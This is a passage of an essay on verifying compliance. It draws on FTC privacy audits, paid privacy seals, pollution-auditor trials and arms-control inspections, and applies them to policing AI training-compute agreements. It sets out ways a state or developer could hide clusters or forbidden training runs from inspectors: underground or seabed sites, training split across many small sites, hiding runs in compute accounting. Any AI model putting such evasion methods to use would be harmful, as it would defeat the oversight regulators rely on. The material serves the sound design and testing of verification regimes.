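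A regulator could still check whether the company has stopped using the models it knows about. It could ask for a list of every model the company has trained since it obtained the data, with training records for each, and have an outsider run lineage tests on the company's current products. This would make it harder to keep selling a banned model under a new name.

The wording "derived in whole or in part" is broad enough to cover a model fine-tuned from a banned one. Under it, a large AI developer might have to destroy a model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train, whereas Kurbo could lose a model and still run a weight-loss app. This larger penalty would be a stronger deterrent, but it would also give a developer that had already used the data much more reason to hide having done so.

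### Assessing what managers say

Facebook was under outside supervision throughout the Cambridge Analytica affair. In 2012 it had agreed to an FTC order that required it to run a privacy programme and have an independent professional assess it every two years for 20 years. The accounting firm PwC did the assessments. In 2018 *The New York Times* reported that PwC had judged Facebook's privacy controls effective for the two years to February 2017, a period that included *The Guardian*'s article and Kogan's certificate.

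One reason is that PwC's assessments were much weaker than the audits FTC officials had described. *Understanding and Improving Privacy "Audits" under FTC Orders* (Gray, 2018) explains that Google and Facebook chose a type of review in which the company's managers write assertions about their own controls and an outside firm then gives an opinion on them. Accountants call this review an "attestation", although the outside firm signs it. The managers also choose the criteria. Gray quotes a security expert who compares a similar certification to a high jump in which the athlete designs the bar.

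In an example that Gray cites, an assessor checks whether the company has a policy that requires strong passwords, while an auditor tries to set up an account with a weak one. Only the auditor would find out if the system didn't enforce the policy.

Google's assessment, under a similar FTC order, had seven points, including that Google had a written privacy programme, had employees working on it and adjusted it when the business changed. The public version of the 2012 assessment was 22 pages long, and the legal scholar Chris Hoofnagle asked how such a short document could cover all the ways Google collected information. Accountants already had a detailed public standard for privacy programmes, but according to Gray both companies used custom checklists that looked nothing like it. The FTC published the assessments with heavy redactions, so outsiders could not easily judge them.

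The choice of standard matters most when a company makes an honest mistake. Gray observes that most FTC privacy cases come from problems the company overlooked or failed to explain to consumers. Managers can't write an assertion about a risk they haven't noticed, so an assessor who starts from their assertions will rarely find it.

Facebook also controlled the evidence, which gave it an advantage over its assessor. In a complaint that accompanied a new settlement, the Justice Department (2019) alleged that Facebook's assessment reports described controls for detecting developers who misused data. The platform had more than 36 million outside apps in 2012, and Facebook generally did not screen them before giving them access to users' data. An automated tool checked that each app linked to a privacy policy, but nobody checked what the policy said. When Facebook caught a developer breaking the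 rules, its response depended partly on how much money the developer brought in. Facebook did not tell its assessor about this practice, and it does not appear in any of the assessments.

Facebook had the right to audit developers itself. Gray cites an interview in *The Guardian* with a former employee, Sandy Parakilas, who tried and failed in 2011 and 2012 to persuade senior executives to use that right. By 2018 Facebook's records were so poor that it couldn't work out where most of the data had gone.

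A weak assessment can also make enforcement harder. When the FTC pursued the identity-protection company LifeLock in 2015, Commissioner Maureen Ohlhausen argued in a dissent that the agency should not fault data security that an outside assessor had approved. If regulators accepted her argument, a company could gain some legal protection by hiring a lenient assessor. Gray wants the FTC to state clearly that passing an assessment doesn't protect a company from prosecution.

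### New rules for the assessor

In July 2019 Facebook agreed to pay a $5 billion penalty and accept a stricter order. The FTC (2019) left the company to choose its assessor, subject to the agency's approval, but changed the terms in several ways:

- No finding may rest primarily on what managers assert or attest.
- The assessor must list the evidence for each finding, such as documents, samples, tests and interviews, and explain why it is sufficient.
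- Facebook must tell the assessor all material facts.
- The assessor must give its working documents to the FTC on request and cannot withhold any as confidential.
- Facebook can replace the assessor only with the approval of a board committee of independent directors, who also meet the assessor every quarter without managers present.

The order combines these rules with attestation. Outside app developers must certify every year that they follow Facebook's rules, and Facebook must also monitor them through manual reviews, automated scans and yearly audits or other testing. It may no longer enforce its rules more leniently for developers that bring in a lot of money. Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, must certify the company's compliance every quarter, and the FTC says a false certification exposes him to personal civil and criminal penalties. But he may rely on his own knowledge,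 certificates from his staff and summaries of internal reports, which is much less than the duty to inquire that a serious attestation needs.

Supporters of audit can point to the work of Protiviti, the consulting firm Facebook hired next. Its first assessment, which covered the six months to April 2021, ran to 230 pages and concluded that the privacy programme needed "substantial additional work", according to MLex's *Facebook's comprehensive privacy improvements after US FTC order had gaps and weaknesses*. Facebook's own announcement, *Completing a Six-Month Independent Privacy Assessment* (2021), stressed how much the company had improved and how well it had cooperated. When the FTC proposed tighter restrictions in May 2023, it cited the gaps Protiviti had found. The company, by then called Meta, described the move as baseless and said it had spent vast resources on its privacy programme,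 according to Insurance Journal (2023).

So an assessor that a company had chosen and paid for wrote a critical report, and a regulator used it against the company. Sceptics can fairly reply that it was an easy time to be critical. Criticism in a first report on a six-month-old programme falls mostly on past practices, and the company was under close scrutiny after a $5 billion penalty. Assessments continue for 20 years, and an equally tough eighth report would be more impressive. The FTC also took 22 months to act on Protiviti's findings.

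The FTC soon made similar rules standard. In January 2020 Andrew Smith, then head of its consumer protection bureau, wrote that new data security orders would require assessors to identify the evidence behind their conclusions, including independent sampling, interviews and document reviews. Assessors must therefore do some checking of their own, but they still decide which tests to run, so an assessor who samples 20 tidy records has complied.

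US financial auditors work under strict rules and have their own inspector, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. In a 2011 report that Gray cites, the board found serious problems in more than a third of the PwC financial audits it had examined, including too much reliance on what managers said. The board did discover these problems, though sceptics can take them as proof that the incentive survives strict rules. Gray identifies no equivalent body that checks privacy assessors' work.

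### Privacy seals that companies paid for

The incentive to please the client should be strongest when the checker makes its money by selling certificates. TRUSTe, a company founded as a nonprofit in 1997, sold seals that websites displayed to show they met its privacy standards. It told the public it reviewed every certified company each year. In 2014 the FTC alleged that TRUSTe had skipped this review more than 1,000 times between 2006 and January 2013. TRUSTe replied that this was less than 10% of the reviews due in that period, and settled for $200,000.

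Both figures can be true, and together they imply that TRUSTe owed more than 10,000 reviews. Missing fewer than one in ten would be a respectable record for a busy inspector, but a visitor to a website couldn't tell whether TRUSTe had missed that site's review. The settlement came to less than $200 per missed review, which may well be less than the reviews would have cost.

The FTC case concerned skipped reviews, not the quality of completed ones. Benjamin Edelman, an economist then at Harvard, examined whether certified sites were trustworthy in *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications*, first presented in 2006. He compared TRUSTe's clients with the other sites on a list of more than 500,000 popular websites. His ratings came from SiteAdvisor, a company whose software visited websites, downloaded their programs and gave them email addresses to see whether spam followed. SiteAdvisor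 rated 5.4% of the certified sites untrustworthy, against 2.5% of the others.

Edelman's explanation is that dishonest sites gain more from a seal than honest sites with good reputations do. If the seal is easy to get, dishonest sites apply more often, and the seal becomes a slight warning sign. The effect remained when he compared only complex commercial sites. BBBOnLine, a rival, was somewhat stricter about which sites it certified, and sites with its seal were slightly more trustworthy than average. This suggests that a stricter check can keep the worst applicants away.

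A weakness of the comparison is that TRUSTe mainly certified that a site's privacy policy met its standards, while SiteAdvisor measured the email the site sent. A site can honestly disclose that it will send a lot of email, so some of the "untrustworthy" sites may have deserved their seals. But visitors probably thought the seal vouched for more than the privacy policy. AI companies could exploit the same confusion by advertising an audit at the lowest of Brundage and colleagues' assurance levels without explaining how little it covered.

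### Regulators as auditors

A regulator can avoid the problem of a paying client by doing the audit itself. After the Cambridge Analytica affair, the ICO audited 14 organisations, including the main British political parties, credit reference agencies and data brokers. It can issue a compulsory notice when an organisation refuses an audit. The Liberal Democrats, the campaign group Leave.EU and the insurer Eldon all appealed against such notices and lost at a tribunal. Leave.EU and Eldon appealed again, and in October 2020 the ICO still hadn't finished their audits. Delays like that could give an organisation that is secretly breaking the rules time to hide the evidence.

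California's privacy regulator has the power to audit companies with or without notice. It has begun its first sectoral audit, which examines companies across one industry instead of a single suspect. A company in such an audit can't complain that the agency has singled it out, and auditors can compare companies' answers. If nine of ten similar companies can produce a record and the tenth says it's impossible, the auditors have reason to examine that company more closely.

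The agency can't visit every business, so California also requires many larger ones to arrange yearly cybersecurity audits, with the first reports due in 2028. The regulations include the remedy supporters favour, the Facebook order's rule that findings may not rest primarily on managers' assertions. But they leave the sceptics' objection unresolved, because a business may use its own employees as auditors if they are sufficiently independent of the staff they examine.

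Gray suggests a compromise in which the FTC hires and directs the assessor and the company pays. She thinks the agency could do this despite a federal law that restricts how agencies receive money from outside their budgets. The FTC's 2016 order against the marketing company Herbalife comes close to this arrangement. The auditor needs the agency's approval for its work plan and budget, and the agency can dismiss the auditor. An AI regulator or a publisher's contract could use the same terms. The publisher's contract described earlier requires an auditor acceptable to both sides but does not specify who approves the work plan.

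### Separating the payer from the rules

The best evidence on whether it matters who pays an auditor comes from a two-year trial in the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants normally choose and pay the auditors who measure their pollution. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran the trial with 473 plants and published the results in 2013 as *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*. For about half the plants, they assigned the auditor at random and paid a fixed fee from a central pool. Other teams remeasured some of the same chimneys to check the auditors' readings.

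Under the normal system, auditors reported a suspicious number of readings just below the legal limit, but true emissions were typically higher. Auditors under the reformed system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the limit. Plants also polluted less, presumably because they expected an honest report.

The trial strongly supports reform but doesn't settle the dispute, because it introduced repeat measurements at the same time as it changed who chose and paid the auditor. Sceptics can attribute the result to the new payer, and supporters of rules to the repeat measurements. Pollution is also easier to remeasure than a privacy programme or an AI company's safety practices.

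Regulators could separate the two explanations by dividing companies at random into four groups:

| | Nobody repeats the assessor's tests | A second team repeats some of the tests |
|---|---|---|
| **Company chooses and pays the assessor** | Group A | Group B |
| **Regulator chooses the assessor and pays from a common fund** | Group C | Group D |

Every group would use the same written standard. To measure the recognition rate, the regulator would plant ten faults at each company with the help of one or two employees sworn to secrecy. In a privacy trial, one fault might be an app that secretly resells users' data to a buyer working for the regulator. At an AI company, it might be a dataset that the records list as deleted but that is still in a backup. With 20 companies in each group, each group's assessors would face 200 planted faults. If one group found half the faults and another found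 two-thirds, the difference would be too large to attribute to chance, unless assessors tended to find or miss all the faults at a company together.

If Group B did as well as Group D, the supporters of audit would be right that good rules can offset the influence of a paying client. If Group D did clearly better, regulators should choose the assessor even where the rules are strict. If every group missed most of the faults, who paid would matter less, and the money would be better spent on more access and better tests for assessors.

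Companies could also run a cheaper comparison on real faults by letting a company-chosen team and a regulator-chosen team examine the same systems separately. Suppose that the company's team finds 12 faults, the regulator's team finds 20, and 8 are on both lists. The company's team found 8 of the regulator's 20, a recognition rate of 40%. The regulator's team found 8 of the company's 12, or 67%. If the two teams search independently, the total number of faults is about

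12 × 20 / 8 = 30

so between them they found 24 and missed about six. The true number is probably higher, because a fault that the company has hidden well is likely to escape both teams.

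## Can a check find what was never declared? The record of arms control

Two teams of assessors can both miss a fault even where they are allowed to look, and neither can find one in a building that the company never mentioned. Governments can hide buildings much better than companies can, because they control the police, the borders and the electricity grid.

Signed declarations, inspections and technical tests all work best on activity that the prover has declared. Optimists think that any secret project big enough to matter leaves traces that a verifier with satellites, informants and a right to visit can follow. Pessimists think that a determined state will comply at its declared sites and cheat somewhere else. The long history of arms control can help settle this disagreement, because several states have hidden weapons programmes from their treaty partners and some of those programmes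 were later discovered.

| Case | What the state declared | What others could check | What it hid | What gave it away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet biological weapons, 1975–1992 | That it had none | Nothing | A programme with tens of thousands of staff | An accident and defectors |
| Iraq, until 1991 | Part of one nuclear research centre | The declared part, twice a year | Several methods of enriching uranium | Inspections after a lost war, guided by intelligence |
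| North Korea, 1992 | Under 100 grams of plutonium | Declared sites, with samples | More plutonium, amount unknown | Chemical analysis, then satellite images |
| US and Soviet (later Russian) missiles, from 1988 | The number, type and location of missiles | Declared bases and test flights | A banned Russian missile, according to the United States | Intelligence on test flights |

### The Soviet germ programme

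The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, bans the development and stockpiling of germ weapons but gives nobody the right to inspect. A country that suspects another can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The Soviet Union joined the treaty but expanded its weapons programme anyway, hiding part of it in a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat.

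In April 1979 anthrax killed at least 66 people in the city of Sverdlovsk. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, and in 1988 they convinced some Western scientists, including the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson. After the Soviet Union collapsed, Meselson led a team to the city. Their paper, *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (1994), mapped where the victims had been on 2 April and showed that most were in a narrow strip downwind of a military laboratory. Investigators could have made that map years earlier if the Soviet Union had let them in.

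A Biopreparat director, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989 and described the programme. American and British experts then visited four of its sites in January 1991. Their hosts could easily give innocent explanations for almost everything, because vaccine plants and weapons plants use much of the same equipment. But at one site a researcher told a British visitor that he was working with the smallpox virus, which the laboratory was not permitted to keep. President Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed.

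The signed pledge neither prevented nor revealed the programme, but it gave the two governments grounds to demand a visit once they had Pasechnik's account. AI has the same problem as vaccine plants, because permitted and forbidden training runs use the same chips. In 2001 the United States rejected a proposed inspection system for the convention, arguing that it wouldn't catch cheaters and would expose companies' secrets. Critics of AI inspections now make both objections.

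### What the inspectors missed in Iraq

*IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq* (Thorne, 1992) recounts that inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) visited Iraq's Tuwaitha nuclear research centre twice a year. They saw the declared reactors, a fuel laboratory and a store, which took up little more than a quarter of the site. In an account published by PNNL, a US national laboratory, someone who helped prepare the later inspections recalls that earth banks 30 to 40 metres high hid what was behind them from inspectors.

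After Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, the Security Council gave the IAEA much wider powers. The first team soon located most of the declared nuclear material, so the old checks had worked reasonably well on the material they covered. The team also visited Tarmiya, where Iraq said it made electrical transformers. Somebody had stripped the wrecked buildings of equipment, but the inspectors noticed that the site had needed a huge amount of electricity and had rows of identical distribution cabinets, neither of which fitted a transformer factory.

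When the team left, reconnaissance photographs showed Iraqis digging up large discs near Tuwaitha. The discs were magnets for machines that separate the uranium needed for a bomb from ordinary uranium. Veterans of the American wartime bomb project studied photographs of Tarmiya and helped to identify what had been there.

The next team asked to see the equipment at a military camp. Iraq kept them out for three days, and by then the equipment was gone. When new intelligence showed where it was, the inspectors arrived at another camp without warning. While guards held them at the gate, two of them climbed a water tower and saw a convoy leaving by the back. Two others chased it by car and photographed nearly a hundred vehicles carrying the equipment. Iraq soon admitted to three enrichment methods and nearly 400 tonnes of uranium that it had never reported.

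The search worked because the inspectors had intelligence, surprise and the right to go almost anywhere. A country that hasn't just lost a war is unlikely to grant that much access, but many countries have since granted part of it. In 1997 the IAEA adopted a model agreement, the Additional Protocol, which countries can accept on top of ordinary inspections. It covers "both declared and possible undeclared activities", according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Additional Protocol* (2021).

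Countries that accept it must report more, including uranium mines, some research and the manufacture of centrifuges. Inspectors can visit those places at 24 hours' notice, as Baker explains in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023). Baker was later the lead author on the six-layer scheme for AI. Inspectors can also ask to take samples anywhere else in the country, though the government may say it can't arrange access and offer a nearby location instead.

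The IAEA relies mainly on tips from national intelligence agencies to know where to ask. Baker considers these tips irreplaceable and finds that the IAEA has no equally thorough method of its own for finding secret sites. The IAEA is also slow to conclude that all of a country's nuclear material is in peaceful use. *EU statement agenda item 5c safeguards*, a 2026 statement from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), reports that the IAEA has reached this conclusion for 75 countries and is still deciding for another 63 that have accepted the protocol.

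### North Korea's plutonium

In North Korea, evidence from a declared site showed that the country's declaration was incomplete. In May 1992 North Korea told the IAEA that it had extracted plutonium from used reactor fuel only once, in 1990. It showed inspectors less than 100 grams of plutonium (Fischer, 1997, *The DPRK's Violation of its NPT Safeguards Agreement with the IAEA*). The inspectors sampled both the plutonium and the waste from extracting it.

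Samples like these can be dated by how much of their plutonium-241 has turned into another element, americium. Half of the plutonium-241 does so every 14 years. Extracting plutonium from used fuel removes the americium that has already formed, so any americium in the sample formed after the extraction. About 5% of the plutonium-241 has turned into americium after one year, and about 9% after two. Plutonium from a single extraction should all give the same age.

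The IAEA's analyses showed that there had been several extractions. The waste also didn't match the plutonium, which implied that more plutonium existed, but the samples couldn't show how much. The IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993) says that the missing amount could be grams or kilograms, and several kilograms are enough for a bomb.

American satellite images then showed two structures that looked like stores for nuclear waste, with trees planted to disguise them. Inspectors had briefly visited one, a building under military control that appeared to have a single storey, and later learned that it had another level underground. North Korea refused to let them return, partly because the site was military and partly because the IAEA was using another country's intelligence. When the IAEA formally demanded access, North Korea announced that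 it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

In 1994 North Korea unloaded its reactor so haphazardly that inspectors could no longer reconstruct the fuel's history. A deal with the United States later that year froze the programme but postponed access to the two sites for at least five years. North Korea tested its first nuclear weapon in 2006. The IAEA had caught the false declaration within months, but other countries had no way to stop the programme without a war.

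### Missiles on a shared list

The United States and the Soviet Union built a more complete system for missiles. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km, and the two sides destroyed 2,692 of them by 1991. The START treaties, beginning in 1991, limited long-range weapons, and the last of these treaties, New START, took effect in 2011.

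Under all of these treaties, each side gave the other a list of its missiles, with types and locations, and reported changes. Inspectors then visited listed sites, 10 to 28 times a year depending on the treaty, mostly to count and measure. Each government used its satellites and spies, not these inspections, to look for secret sites. Under the INF Treaty, American inspectors also lived outside a missile factory at Votkinsk in Russia and checked departing vehicles large enough to carry a banned missile. Baker notes that New START dropped this kind of permanent monitoring, reportedly because it was expensive and not very useful.

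A New START inspection was a random check. Each side could make up to 18 visits a year, and ten of those could include a warhead count. The inspectors chose a base, received a list of how many warheads each missile there carried, picked one missile and counted its warheads. If 10% of the missiles carried more than the list said, ten such counts would find at least one with a probability of

1 − 0.9¹⁰

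or about 65% a year, and 96% over three years. According to buzb.uz's *New START expires*, the two sides carried out over 300 inspections and exchanged more than 25,000 notifications.

In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a cruise missile that the INF Treaty banned. US officials later said Russia had tried to disguise the tests by firing the missile over a long distance from a fixed launcher, which the treaty allowed for missiles meant for ships or aircraft, and over a short distance from a mobile launcher. Each test looked legal on its own. Inspections under the treaty had ended in 2001, so American intelligence had to connect the tests without them. Russia denied that the missile exceeded the treaty's range limit, and the United States left the treaty in 2019.

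A verifier can lose the ability to confirm compliance when inspections stop, as the United States did under New START. Inspections paused in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in 2023. The US government could then say only that Russia may have slightly exceeded the warhead limit during parts of 2024, according to a finding quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*.

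New START expired on 5 February 2026. Russia had offered to respect the limits for another year without verification, but the United States didn't reply and wants a new treaty instead, according to *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (Liang, 2026). In late September the Kremlin said that talks on a replacement should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*). In November the American, Chinese and Russian leaders agreed in Shenzhen on the need to reduce nuclear risks, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik (Blinova, 2026, *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization*), but the agreement doesn't bring back inspections.

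### How much will a rival let inspectors see?

Rivals have accepted more intrusive inspections over time. The Soviet Union refused inspections in the first missile agreements of 1972 because it feared espionage, but fifteen years later it let American inspectors live outside a missile factory. It helped that both sides had worked out how to show inspectors one fact without revealing others.

One method is *managed access*, in which the host limits what inspectors see but must still answer the question that prompted the inspection. The host may cover equipment, lock away papers, switch off screens or let inspectors choose a few rooms at random. Under New START, the host could put covers over the warheads so that inspectors could count them without seeing their exact shape. The IAEA offered to discuss such arrangements with North Korea, provided its inspectors could still take samples.

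Since 1997, the Chemical Weapons Convention has allowed any member to demand an inspection almost anywhere in another member's territory, subject to managed access. No member did so in the treaty's first 25 years. An inspection that finds nothing embarrasses the country that demanded it and invites a demand in return, so a right to inspect undeclared sites may deter less than its wording suggests.

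Another method is an *information barrier*. A warhead's radiation can prove that it is real, but a detailed reading would also reveal its design, so engineers put the detector behind electronics that show only a green or red light. The host has to trust that the device won't leak design information, and the inspector has to trust that the light is accurate. Network taps have the same problem.

Glaser, Barak and Goldston proposed a way around this in *A Zero-Knowledge Protocol for Nuclear Warhead Verification* (2014). Their method never records the secret measurement in the first place:

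1. Inspectors pick a warhead from a deployed missile to serve as the reference. A country is unlikely to put fakes on missiles it relies on.
2. The host prepares two sets of neutron detectors and secretly gives each detector a starting count. Suppose that the agreed total is 5,000 and that a real warhead lets 2,000 neutrons through to a certain detector. The host starts that detector at 3,000.
3. The inspectors choose at random which set goes behind the reference and which behind the warhead they want to check.
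4. A beam of neutrons passes through each object and adds to the counts.
5. If both are real, every detector reads about 5,000, with random scatter of around 70. The inspectors see a blank picture that reveals nothing about the design.

If a fake let 2,300 neutrons through at that spot, the detector would read 5,300, a difference more than four times the usual scatter. The host could choose starting counts that suit the fake, but those would give the wrong total behind the reference. Because the host can't know where each set will go, it has a 50% chance of being caught in each round and about a 97% chance over five rounds. The detectors can be droplets of liquid that turn into bubbles when neutrons hit them, so there are no electronics to tamper with. In a 2016 experiment, Goldston, Glaser and colleagues used the idea to tell apart arrangements of metal cubes.

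This is an elegant answer to the secrecy problem, but it checks only the warheads the host presents. Zero-knowledge proofs of training have the same limit, because they would not reveal a second run in an undeclared building.

Inspectors could check whether a suspicious building contained thousands of AI chips without seeing any code or weights. They would measure the power supply and follow the cooling pipes, and the host could cover almost everything else. A host with a secret military computing centre might still refuse inspection, as North Korea did, even if the agreement treated refusal as a breach.

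### Chips instead of uranium

Nuclear inspectors track uranium and plutonium because nobody can build a bomb without one or the other. The obvious equivalent in AI is the advanced chip. Its supply chain is even narrower than TSMC's dominance suggests. Only three firms make the fast memory these chips need, and one company, ASML, makes the machines that print the chips' finest circuits, according to Koopmanschap and Barten.

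For this reason, Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips from the factory than rely on detecting secret data centres. They also argue that inspectors' access can often make up for missing technology. MIRI's *Summary* of their work compares chip-counting visits to inspections under START.

Tracking new chips doesn't reveal where the old ones are, so the verifier is in the position the IAEA was in with North Korea's plutonium. Koopmanschap and Barten's guess of around a million unaccounted-for chips leaves a lot of room for error. If they were all as fast as an H100 and in one place, they could in principle finish a run of 10²⁷ operations in under twelve days. Most of them probably belong to many ordinary owners, but the verifier would have to establish that at the start. If no new chips go untracked after that, the hidden stock can only shrink as chips fail, unlike plutonium, which lasts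 for thousands of years.

Past use is also harder to detect with chips than with uranium. Work with uranium leaves particles on walls and equipment that inspectors can sometimes find years later. A chip that has finished a forbidden run and had its memory wiped looks like any other. The nearest thing to North Korea's mismatched samples might be a model that seems too capable for its declared training. If a developer reports a run of 10²⁴ operations and the model performs like one trained with 10²⁶, an inspector should ask what explains the gap. But the developer could reply that it has better algorithms, which might be true.

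Some of the IAEA's work doesn't depend on radioactivity. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) compares 24 of the agency's tools with possible equivalents for AI. The easiest to copy is a database of news, trade records, scientific papers and other public sources, because researchers could start one without anyone's permission. A compulsory list of the hardware in each data centre is much harder, because it requires an international body with the power to demand it.

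Weights and training data have no equivalent supply chain. Once a secret training run ends, the state can copy the model to ordinary drives and switch off the cluster. A verifier therefore has to find the cluster while the state is building or using it.

### Finding a data centre from outside

Large clusters are hard to build in secret. The sites tracked in Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* took between 1 and 3.6 years of construction to reach a gigawatt of capacity. During that time, satellites can photograph the halls, electrical substations, backup generators and cooling equipment. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compared such images with official accounts of two sites, in Ajman and Memphis, and concluded that company announcements and permits aren't reliable enough on their own.

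Ordinary photographs can't show how many chips a building holds, and in some hot countries even the substations are indoors. Thermal images help show whether a site is running. In December 2025 the company SatVu released one with a resolution of 3.5 metres, according to Satellite Evolution's *SatVu releases first-of-its-kind thermal image revealing true operational activity* (2025). It showed heat from cooling systems and substations at a data centre in Texas. But that site belongs to a bitcoin mining company, and heat doesn't reveal whether the chips are mining bitcoin or training a model.

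Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, drew up an early list of ten methods, five of which need little or no cooperation from the suspect. They also gave ways to evade each of those five. Most of the evasions create new traces:

| What the verifier looks for | How a state could evade it | What might still give it away |
|---|---|---|
| Buildings and heat | Build underground and pump the heat into a lake or the sea | Digging, lorries and warm water |
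| Electricity use | Put the site inside a power plant | A plant that burns more fuel than its sales explain |
| Chip imports | Use older chips or make them at home | More chips and more power for the same work, or a chip factory |
| Large payments | Buy through shell companies | Deliveries to a real address |
| Employees who talk | Keep the team small | Slower work, and experts who vanish from public life |

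*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* examines whether a data center could be hidden on the seabed. A cluster of 100,000 H100s there would need 150 to 200 megawatts, which the study finds an undersea cable could easily supply. Repairs would be the main difficulty, because technicians can't reach a sealed capsule to clean a cable or replace a part. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on about 16,000 H100s, unexpected faults interrupted the run 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. Heat from a capsule would be hard to detect except in shallow, calm water. Laying the power cable might be easier to detect, since perhaps only 20 to 30 ships in the world can do it and their movements are usually public. According to the study, underground or disguised sites on land are more likely.

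False leads become a problem with smaller sites. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts, few enough for an inspectorate to visit them all. But a cluster of 1,000 H100s uses the kind of cooling equipment found on about 3% of American commercial buildings, or roughly 180,000. If software wrongly flagged 1% of those, inspectors would have 1,800 false leads in one country, which would take 100 years to check at New START's rate of 18 visits a year.

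A state could therefore spread a large run over a hundred sites of 1,000 chips each. Scher and Thiergart expect this sort of distributed training to become a standard way to cheat, and think that inspectors may have to monitor fairly small data centres. But each extra site also brings more deliveries, more staff and another chance of a mistake. If each had only a 3% chance of discovery in a year, the chance that somebody would find at least one of the hundred would be

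1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰

or about 95%. This assumes that the discoveries are independent and that inspectors recognise what they have found. A state that disguised every site as the same ordinary business could lower the figure a lot.

Inspectors also have to consider hidden rooms in declared buildings. Baker and colleagues suggest copying the IAEA's practice of comparing a plant's design with the finished building. At Tuwaitha, this would have meant looking behind the earth banks.

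### Two readings of the same record

Baker takes the hopeful view, arguing that the strongest verification system for each type of nuclear treaty has had no known major failure and detected the few known serious violations. Earlier, weaker systems did fail, but governments learned from those failures, as they did after Iraq. On this view, countries should start with an incomplete system for AI that they can tighten quickly, and develop ways to inspect chips without exposing secrets. With that preparation, Baker argues, the main difficulties would be no worse than those that nuclear inspectors managed.

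Sceptics can object that this record covers only known violations, since nobody can count those that remain secret. The Soviet germ programme stayed largely hidden for well over a decade. The Additional Protocol has also had few real tests, perhaps because the countries that accept it mostly have nothing to hide. Baker finds only one country, Iran, that is known to have pursued a weapons programme while applying it. Inspectors discovered that Iran had done undeclared work but could not establish the details.

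Speed is a bigger concern for AI. Suppose that a secret project has a 30% chance of discovery each year (the figure is invented). A ten-year weapons programme would have a 97% chance of being discovered, compared with 11% for a four-month training run. If the state first needs two years to build the site, and the verifier can notice the construction, the chance for the training run rises to about 56%. The hopeful reading therefore depends on catching the project before training begins. It is much weaker if the state can use a cluster it hid before the agreement, or one it built for a permitted purpose and left off the list.

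The four cases support the optimists on large projects that take years and the pessimists on almost everything else. Declared sites sometimes provided the first clue, as with Tarmiya, which Iraq had declared as a transformer factory, and the samples from North Korea. But inspectors needed outside intelligence to follow up these clues, and most countries don't have spy satellites. If an AI agreement relied on American intelligence to find Chinese clusters and Chinese intelligence to find American ones, other countries would have to decide whose claims to believe.

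### A search for planted clusters

Governments could measure much of this before they sign anything, by running exercises like those used in arms control. In 2014 the organisation that monitors the nuclear test ban sent inspectors to Jordan to search a large area for signs of a simulated explosion. Britain and Norway had earlier practised inspecting the dismantling of a mock warhead, with Norway playing the country that owned it. Wasil and colleagues call for similar exercises in which one team tries to defeat an AI verification system.

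The United States and China could run a joint exercise in which each hides clusters on its own territory, or on a willing third country's, and challenges the other to find them. To save money, the hiding team could use existing clusters that aren't publicly known. It could also use banks of electric heaters as decoys, since they draw power and give off heat like a data centre. The exercise should cover several cluster sizes, such as 100, 1,000 and 10,000 H100s, with 20 sites of each. Some sites should be built during the exercise, because clusters are easiest to find during construction.

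The searchers would begin with satellite images and public records. After six months they would get electricity and customs data, and after a year they could make 18 short-notice visits under managed access. At each stage they would report which sites they suspected and how confident they were. The organisers would record the finds, the false alarms and how long each find took.

If the searchers found all 20 sites of one size, the organisers could be 95% confident that the detection rate for similar sites was above 86%. If they found none, they could be equally confident that it was below 14%. The results could guide the treaty's limit on training compute. If the searchers found almost every site with 10,000 chips within a year but hardly any with 1,000, a ban on training runs of 10²⁷ operations would be reasonably enforceable as long as distributed training remained difficult. A ban on runs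 of 10²⁵ would depend mostly on trust and informants.

An exercise can't fully imitate a state willing to imprison people who talk, and both governments would probably not reveal their best methods of hiding and searching. The measured rate would therefore be a rough guide, but still better evidence than the single analysis behind the present estimate of the smallest detectable site.

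## One promise checked three ways: a worked example

Until governments run exercises like that one, anyone designing a system of checks has to assume most of the detection rates. A worked example can still show which assumptions matter most. Suppose that a developer promises a regulator three things for one year. It will not do any training run above 10²⁶ operations, it will not train on the publisher's 4,000 books, and it will not transfer its model's weights to anyone. The example assumes that:

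- The developer has 100,000 H100 chips in 100 halls of 1,000 chips each. Sixty halls train models and forty serve customers.
- Each chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, all year. That is 40% of its peak speed on 16-bit numbers, the same share that Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, assumes for training.
- An hour of chip time costs $2, the price that Baker and colleagues use, and a week of skilled staff time costs $10,000.
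- The books contain 500 million tokens. The developer's model has 400 billion parameters, and its weights fill 0.8 terabytes.
- The developer is a covert cheater.

### How exact the accounting must be

In a year the fleet can do

100,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴ × 3.15 × 10⁷ ≈ 1.3 × 10²⁷

operations, so a forbidden run would take about 8% of its capacity. The developer could use eight halls for the whole year or the entire fleet for 29 days, and the chip time would cost about $140 million. Compute accounting therefore has to explain more than 92% of what the fleet could have done.

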